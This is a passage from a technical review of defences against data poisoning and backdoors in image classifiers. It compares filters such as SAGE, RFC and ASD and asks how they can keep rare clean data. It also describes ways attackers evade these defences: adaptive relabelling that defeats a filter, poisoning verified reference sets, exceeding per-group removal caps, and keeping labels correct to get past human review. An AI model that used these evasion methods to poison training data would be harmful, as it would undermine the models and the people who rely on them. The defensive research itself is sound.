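Researchers often report a filter's performance at a single cut-off, which is useful only to a defender with the same poison rate and costs. A curve of the true positive rate against the false positive rate, over all cut-offs, would also help defenders with other poison rates and costs. The slope of the curve at each cut-off is the likelihood ratio, so a defender can calculate the right-hand side of the cost rule and look for the point where the slope matches it. The curve should show false positive rates far below 1% in detail, since 98% of the examples removed from the million-example dataset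 were clean at a rate of 1%.

Because attacks differ in how much poison they need, evaluations should also show how the attack success rate changes as the filter removes more data. This requires retraining the model at each cut-off, which takes a lot of compute, but even three or four cut-offs are more informative than one. Researchers should also vary the number of poisoned examples and include an attack designed to evade the filter.

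Han and colleagues recommend reporting the numbers of poisoned and clean examples removed alongside every attack success rate, because two filters with the same attack success rate can discard very different amounts of data. Readers can combine these counts with the number of poisoned examples planted and the size of the dataset to calculate whichever false positive measure they prefer.

Evaluations should report the size of each class and known subgroup, and its false positive rate at the same cut-offs. Worst-group accuracy after retraining would show whether removing a group's examples mattered. It should be compared with the accuracy of a model trained on unfiltered data and of one trained after deleting the same number of examples at random, but these comparisons are often missing.

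Detecting a drop in attack success rate from 30% to 10% with 80% reliability takes about 60 trials with the filter and 60 without it, three times as many as in the Tiny ImageNet test.

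## Ways to keep legitimate rare data

If rare clean examples and poison have the same scores, no cut-off can separate them. A defender can try to give the filter better information, or do something less drastic than deleting the examples it flags.

### Comparing images with verified examples

SAGE, the 2026 filter by Han and colleagues, uses a small reference set that includes poison as well as clean images. In the main CIFAR-10 tests, the set has two clean images from each of the ten classes and two poisoned images from the attacked class. It works as follows:

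1. Train a network on a separate dataset, CIFAR-100, so that images of the same class have similar representations.
2. Use this network to measure the similarity s between a suspect image and each of the 22 verified images.
3. Give each verified image a weight of exp(τs), where τ controls how much the most similar images dominate.
4. Delete the suspect image if the two poisoned references hold at least half of the total weight.

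An image equally similar to all 22 references scores 2/22, or 0.09. For the score to reach 0.5, the average poisoned reference must have ten times the weight of the average clean one. An unusual clean image can therefore pass the filter without closely resembling any clean reference, as long as it isn't much more similar to the poisoned ones. A filter with only clean references can't make this comparison, so it must treat every unfamiliar image as suspect.

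SAGE keeps more legitimate data when its clean reference images are balanced across classes. When Han and colleagues balanced them, SAGE wrongly removed about 180 to 220 clean images, compared with about 1,500 to 2,200, or 3–4% of the clean data, when they picked the references at random. With random references, SAGE also needed about five verified poisoned images instead of two to find most of the poison. A likely reason is that 20 random images from ten equal classes leave out one class on average, so clean images from that class have no matching reference.

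The figure for balanced references may be optimistic. In the main experiments, SAGE removed 347 to 506 clean images under the same three attacks at the same strength. Han and colleagues don't explain the difference or report which classes lost images. If all the removed images came from the attacked class, that class lost 8–11% of its clean members.

A reference set balanced across classes can still be unbalanced across subgroups, which this test did not measure. In CelebA, about 6% of the blond people are men, so two random references for the blond class have a 12% chance of including a man. Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues expect defences that rely on 10 to 1,000 clean examples to keep deleting minority examples for this reason. They suggest balancing the reference set by group, but they report no test of either the prediction or the remedy. Finding the minority examples would also take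 effort, because a defender picking CelebA photographs at random would need about 330 to have a 95% chance of including at least one blond man.

### Poison in the reference set

A reference set can also contain poison that the defender has mistaken for clean data. *META-SIFT* (Zeng, Pan and colleagues, 2022) tested five defences that rely on clean examples, then repeated the tests with some poison among those examples.

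| Defence | Poison in reference set | Result with clean set | Result with poison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency detector (finds poisoned images) | 1 of 100 | 99.95% of poison found | 3.1% of poison found |
| MNTD (finds backdoored models) | 10 of 1,000 | 99.9% ranked correctly | 62.8% ranked correctly |
| I-BAU (repairs models) | 8 of 1,000 | Attack succeeds 12.6% of the time | 81.8% |
| Neural Cleanse (repairs models) | 30 of 1,000 | Attack succeeds 18.8% of the time | 62.7% |
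| MW-Net (reweights training data) | 20 of 100 | 91.2% accuracy | 81.8% accuracy |

Zeng and colleagues conclude that such defences deteriorate dramatically with less than 1% poison in the reference set. Their figures show this for only one of the five defences, I-BAU. The frequency detector, the only poison filter in the table, failed at exactly 1%, and MW-Net still helped at 20%. Han and colleagues did not test SAGE with a poisoned image wrongly marked as clean.

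Careful inspection may not keep poison out. In Zeng and colleagues' inspection study, 48 inspectors each checked 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, 100 of them poisoned. They missed about 8% of the poison when the attacker changed only the labels, 11% when the attacker changed both images and labels, and over 86% when the attacker changed only the images. They also wrongly flagged 9% of the clean images.

At these rates, about 9.5% of the images that pass inspection would be poison if the labels were correct, compared with 10% before inspection. If the attacker had changed both images and labels, about 1.3% would be poison, which is still enough to defeat the frequency detector. Inspectors might do better on larger pictures, since CIFAR-10 images are tiny.

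Meta-Sift, a method proposed by Zeng and colleagues, chooses the reference set automatically. It looks for a split of the data in which a model trained on one part does badly on the other. It then takes the images most likely to belong to the clean part, in equal numbers from each class. In their tests, the chosen images contained no poison under a wide range of attacks. But the method judges images by their loss, so it probably favours typical ones, and a very pure reference set may contain few rare examples.

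Experiments can also make reference sets look more useful than they are in practice. *TARE* (2026), which studies how to repair backdoored models, reports that the defender's clean data had not been independent of which images the attacker chose to poison. With a more realistic defender, repairs succeeded in 37 of 48 CIFAR tests instead of 47.

### Representations that never saw the labels

A defender without verified examples can still use a network trained on other data. In *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking*, Dey and Islam (2026) tested this against FLIP, an attack that changes labels but not images. The attacker changed 1,500 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 labels.

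Their filter takes representations from DINOv2, a public image network trained without the CIFAR-10 labels. It averages the representations in each class and flags an image if it matches another class's average better than its own class's. The averages leave out the 20% of each class farthest from its centre, which limits the influence of poison. The table shows how many clean images each filter deleted to catch 90% of the poison.

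| Filter | Trucks relabelled as deer | Dogs relabelled as cats |
|---|---|---|
| Class averages in DINOv2 | 69 | 2,082 |
| SPECTRE | 8,555 | Never reached 90% |
| Activation clustering | 8,630 | 23,617 |
| Spectral signatures | 11,145 | Never reached 90% |
| Highest loss | 14,382 | 29,393 |

The older filters rely on representations from a model that has already learned the false labels, so the mislabelled images no longer stand out. To check this explanation, Dey and Islam trained the same type of network on the true labels, and its representations separated the poison almost perfectly.

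Deleting 69 clean images instead of thousands should spare many rare ones, but Dey and Islam do not say which images the filter deleted. The filter deleted 30 times as many when the attack confused dogs with cats, which suggests that hard examples near the border between two classes are still at risk. A rare subgroup that DINOv2 places close to another class would be too.

The filter is also easy to evade. When the attacker used knowledge of how it worked to choose which dogs to relabel, the filter caught only 1.4% of the poison. A simpler check of each image's neighbours caught 58.5%. Neither check would probably work against poison with correct labels.

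### Checking removals by retraining

A filter that ranks poison better does not always produce a safer model. In one of Dey and Islam's tests, Confident Learning, a method for finding label errors, scored slightly higher than their own filter on a standard measure of ranking quality (0.959 against 0.951). After each filter had deleted the same number of images, the attack succeeded 67% of the time with Confident Learning and 26% of the time with their filter. Instead of relying on scores alone, a defender can retrain the model without the suspect examples and see what changes.

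Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Fair Classification against Poisoning Attacks*, built a filter called RFC around this idea. It requires a clean validation set and a record of each person's group, such as sex or race. Each round has four steps:

1. Within each combination of class and group, find the direction along which the records vary most.
2. Form two candidate sets from the records at the two ends of that direction, each about a tenth of the subgroup.
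3. Retrain the classifier without each candidate set in turn, and score it on the validation set. The score is its accuracy minus a penalty for treating the groups too unequally.
4. Delete the candidate set whose removal gives the best score.

The first two steps resemble spectral signatures, except that the filter compares each person's record only with others in the same subgroup. A record that is unusual for the class but normal for its subgroup should therefore look less suspicious. Retraining can then let the filter keep a candidate set that the model needs. But in every round, the published algorithm deletes the set whose removal scores best, even if deleting nothing would have scored higher. To protect rare data, a defender should also score the option of deleting nothing, and stop when no removal improves on it.

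Xu and colleagues tested RFC on Adult, a set of census records used to predict income, and COMPAS, a set of criminal justice records. They compared it with SEVER, a filter that looks for unusual gradients. The table shows the range of results across five attacks that added 15% poison. For Adult, the fairness gap is the difference in recall between men and women. For COMPAS, it is the largest difference between any racial group's recall and the average.

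| | No filter | SEVER | RFC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, accuracy | 68.6–79.2% | 75.5–79.2% | 79.5–80.2% |
| Adult, fairness gap | 3.9–24.0 points | 2.2–9.1 points | 3.7–5.9 points |
| COMPAS, accuracy | 63.0–67.6% | 58.5–66.3% | 64.5–67.6% |
| COMPAS, fairness gap | 13.7–19.8 points | 11.0–15.5 points | 14.8–15.9 points |

RFC was the most accurate against nearly every attack and kept the fairness gap fairly steady. On COMPAS, though, SEVER had the smaller gap under all five attacks but was less accurate. Accuracy and the fairness gap do not measure how many genuine records each group lost. The smallest group in COMPAS, Hispanic people, received no poison, so the test gives little evidence about poison hidden in a very small group.

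The compute needed for retraining grows with the number of subgroups. RFC trains eight models per round on Adult and 12 on COMPAS, which takes little compute because they are linear classifiers. A dataset with 1,000 classes and two groups in each would require 4,000 models per round. Xu and colleagues left neural networks for future work.

The validation set also limits what retraining can reveal, since accuracy figures for small groups are noisy. Backdoors are a more serious problem because a backdoored model behaves normally on clean data. Deleting the poison would not improve the model's validation score, so RFC would have no basis for choosing that deletion.

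### Keeping images without their labels

A defender can keep suspect images but discard their labels. The model then learns from the labelled images and guesses labels for the rest, which is called semi-supervised learning. *Backdoor Defense via Adaptively Splitting Poisoned Dataset* (Gao, Bai and colleagues, 2023) uses this approach in a method called ASD.

ASD starts its labelled pool with ten verified images per class, then adds the images with the lowest loss. This leaves out hard clean images, whose loss is as high as that of poisoned images. To recover them, ASD makes a temporary copy of the model and trains it for one pass on all the data with the original labels. The loss on poisoned images falls quickly because the trigger is easy to learn, while the loss on hard clean images falls slowly. ASD then moves the images whose loss fell least into the labelled pool.

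The table shows averages over six backdoor attacks, with accuracy first and attack success rate second.

| Dataset | No defence | ASD |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 94.2% / 99.4% | 93.3% / 1.1% |
| GTSRB | 97.4% / 99.9% | 97.0% / 0.1% |
| ImageNet subset | 80.0% / 90.1% | 82.7% / 0.3% |

Without the step that recovers hard images, accuracy reached only about 80% in a CIFAR-10 test with more poison. Gao and colleagues provide some of the best evidence that a defence can stop an attack and still learn from hard clean data, but they report average accuracy, not accuracy by subgroup.

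A rare subgroup could still end up with missing or wrong labels. If its members share a simple, distinctive feature, the temporary model may learn them as quickly as poison, and they will stay unlabelled. The model must then predict their labels, and its errors are most likely on kinds of image that were rare in its training data. For example, it may label an image of a blond man as non-blond.

An attacker can target the reference images or the unlabelled ones. ASD stopped all four attacks tested when up to three of the 100 verified reference images were poisoned, but when four were poisoned, two of the attacks succeeded about 99% of the time. *Rethinking Backdoor Data Poisoning Attacks in the Context of Semi-Supervised Learning* (2022) shows that backdoor attacks can be very effective against semi-supervised training, so a poisoned image can still do harm after its label is removed.

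### Lower weights and corrected labels

A filter can also reduce the weight of suspect examples instead of deleting them. Suppose it cannot distinguish 100 poisoned images from 100 rare clean ones and gives them all a weight of 0.2. Each set then counts roughly as much as 20 full-weight images. If the attack needs the equivalent of 50 full-weight poisoned images, it fails, while the model can still learn something from the rare ones. But an attacker who expects this can plant 250 or more poisoned images.

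MW-Net learns such weights by checking which ones improve performance on a reference set. Zeng and colleagues tested it on data with a fifth of the labels wrong, where it raised accuracy from 70.0% to 91.2% using 100 clean reference images. This result shows that MW-Net can help with wrong labels, but not whether it helps with rare data or backdoors.

*Prototype-Guided Robust Learning against Backdoor Attacks* (2025) gives negative weights to examples whose representations are far from those of a small validation set. The model unlearns these examples until it no longer predicts their labels. For a rare clean image, this could be worse than deletion, because a model that never saw the image might still have classified it correctly. Models trained with anti-backdoor learning, which also unlearns suspect images, had accuracies of 84.1% and 82.7% against two CIFAR-10 attacks, compared with about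 94% for undefended models. Gao and colleagues attribute these losses to clean images among the suspect images.

Correcting labels can turn some poison into useful data. If a defender relabels a plane with a grey pixel from "bird" to "plane", the model learns from the image that the pixel does not mean "bird". The survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* considers label correction a natural fit for mislabelled poison, but poison with plausible labels has no obvious error to correct. An attacker could also mislabel so many examples of a small subgroup that an automatic method changes the correct labels to match. The earlier CIFAR-100 experiment showed that, even without an attacker, correction can lower accuracy unless the rules are stricter for tail classes.

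### Human review of flagged images

Reviewing only the examples a filter flags takes much less work than inspecting a whole dataset. In one of Han and colleagues' tests, SAGE flagged 847 of 50,000 images, of which 500 were poisoned and 347 were clean. A reviewer could look at all 847 and restore those that seem genuine.

At the error rates from the inspection study, the reviewer would restore about 315 of the 347 clean images. The poison in this test had correct labels, so the reviewer would also restore about 430 of the 500 poisoned images, which would probably revive the attack. If the attacker had changed the labels too, the reviewer would restore only about 54 poisoned images. These figures are rough calculations, not measurements, and reviewers may do worse on flagged clean images because those are likely to be unusual.

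Human review is most promising for catching poison with wrong labels. To catch other attacks, the reviewer would need more than the image and its label, such as a record of where the image came from. An attacker who expects human review has a strong incentive to leave the labels correct.

### Limits on removals from each group

A defender can also cap the share of any class or subgroup that the filter may delete. The closest test of this comes from Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues, who modified EPIC so that it could not delete underrepresented examples. The change improved worst-group accuracy on CelebA, and the modified filter still stopped the attack.

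A real defender could not copy that experiment exactly, because the researchers knew which examples were genuine and protected only those. The poisoned photographs showed men with the label "blond", so a rule based on recorded labels and sex would have protected them too. There were about 146 genuine photographs of blond men and 163 poisoned ones. If deletions from this group were capped at 10%, the filter could remove at most 31 of these 309 images, so at least 132 poisoned ones would remain.

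A cap can also fail for a large class. In Dey and Islam's experiment, relabelling dogs as cats put nearly all of the 1,500 poisoned images in the cat class, where they made up about 23% of the images. A filter that may remove at most 5% of each class would leave more than three-quarters of them in place. An attacker who knows the cap can plant more poison in one group than the filter may remove. The separate thresholds and copied images discussed earlier for rare classes have a similar weakness.

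A safer proposal is to use the cap to trigger an investigation. If a filter is about to delete more than a set share of a group, it stops, and the defender investigates that group using verified examples, provenance records or a retrained model. This avoids automatically trusting or discarding the group. However, it works only for groups the defender has recorded, and it still needs testing against an attacker who knows the rule.
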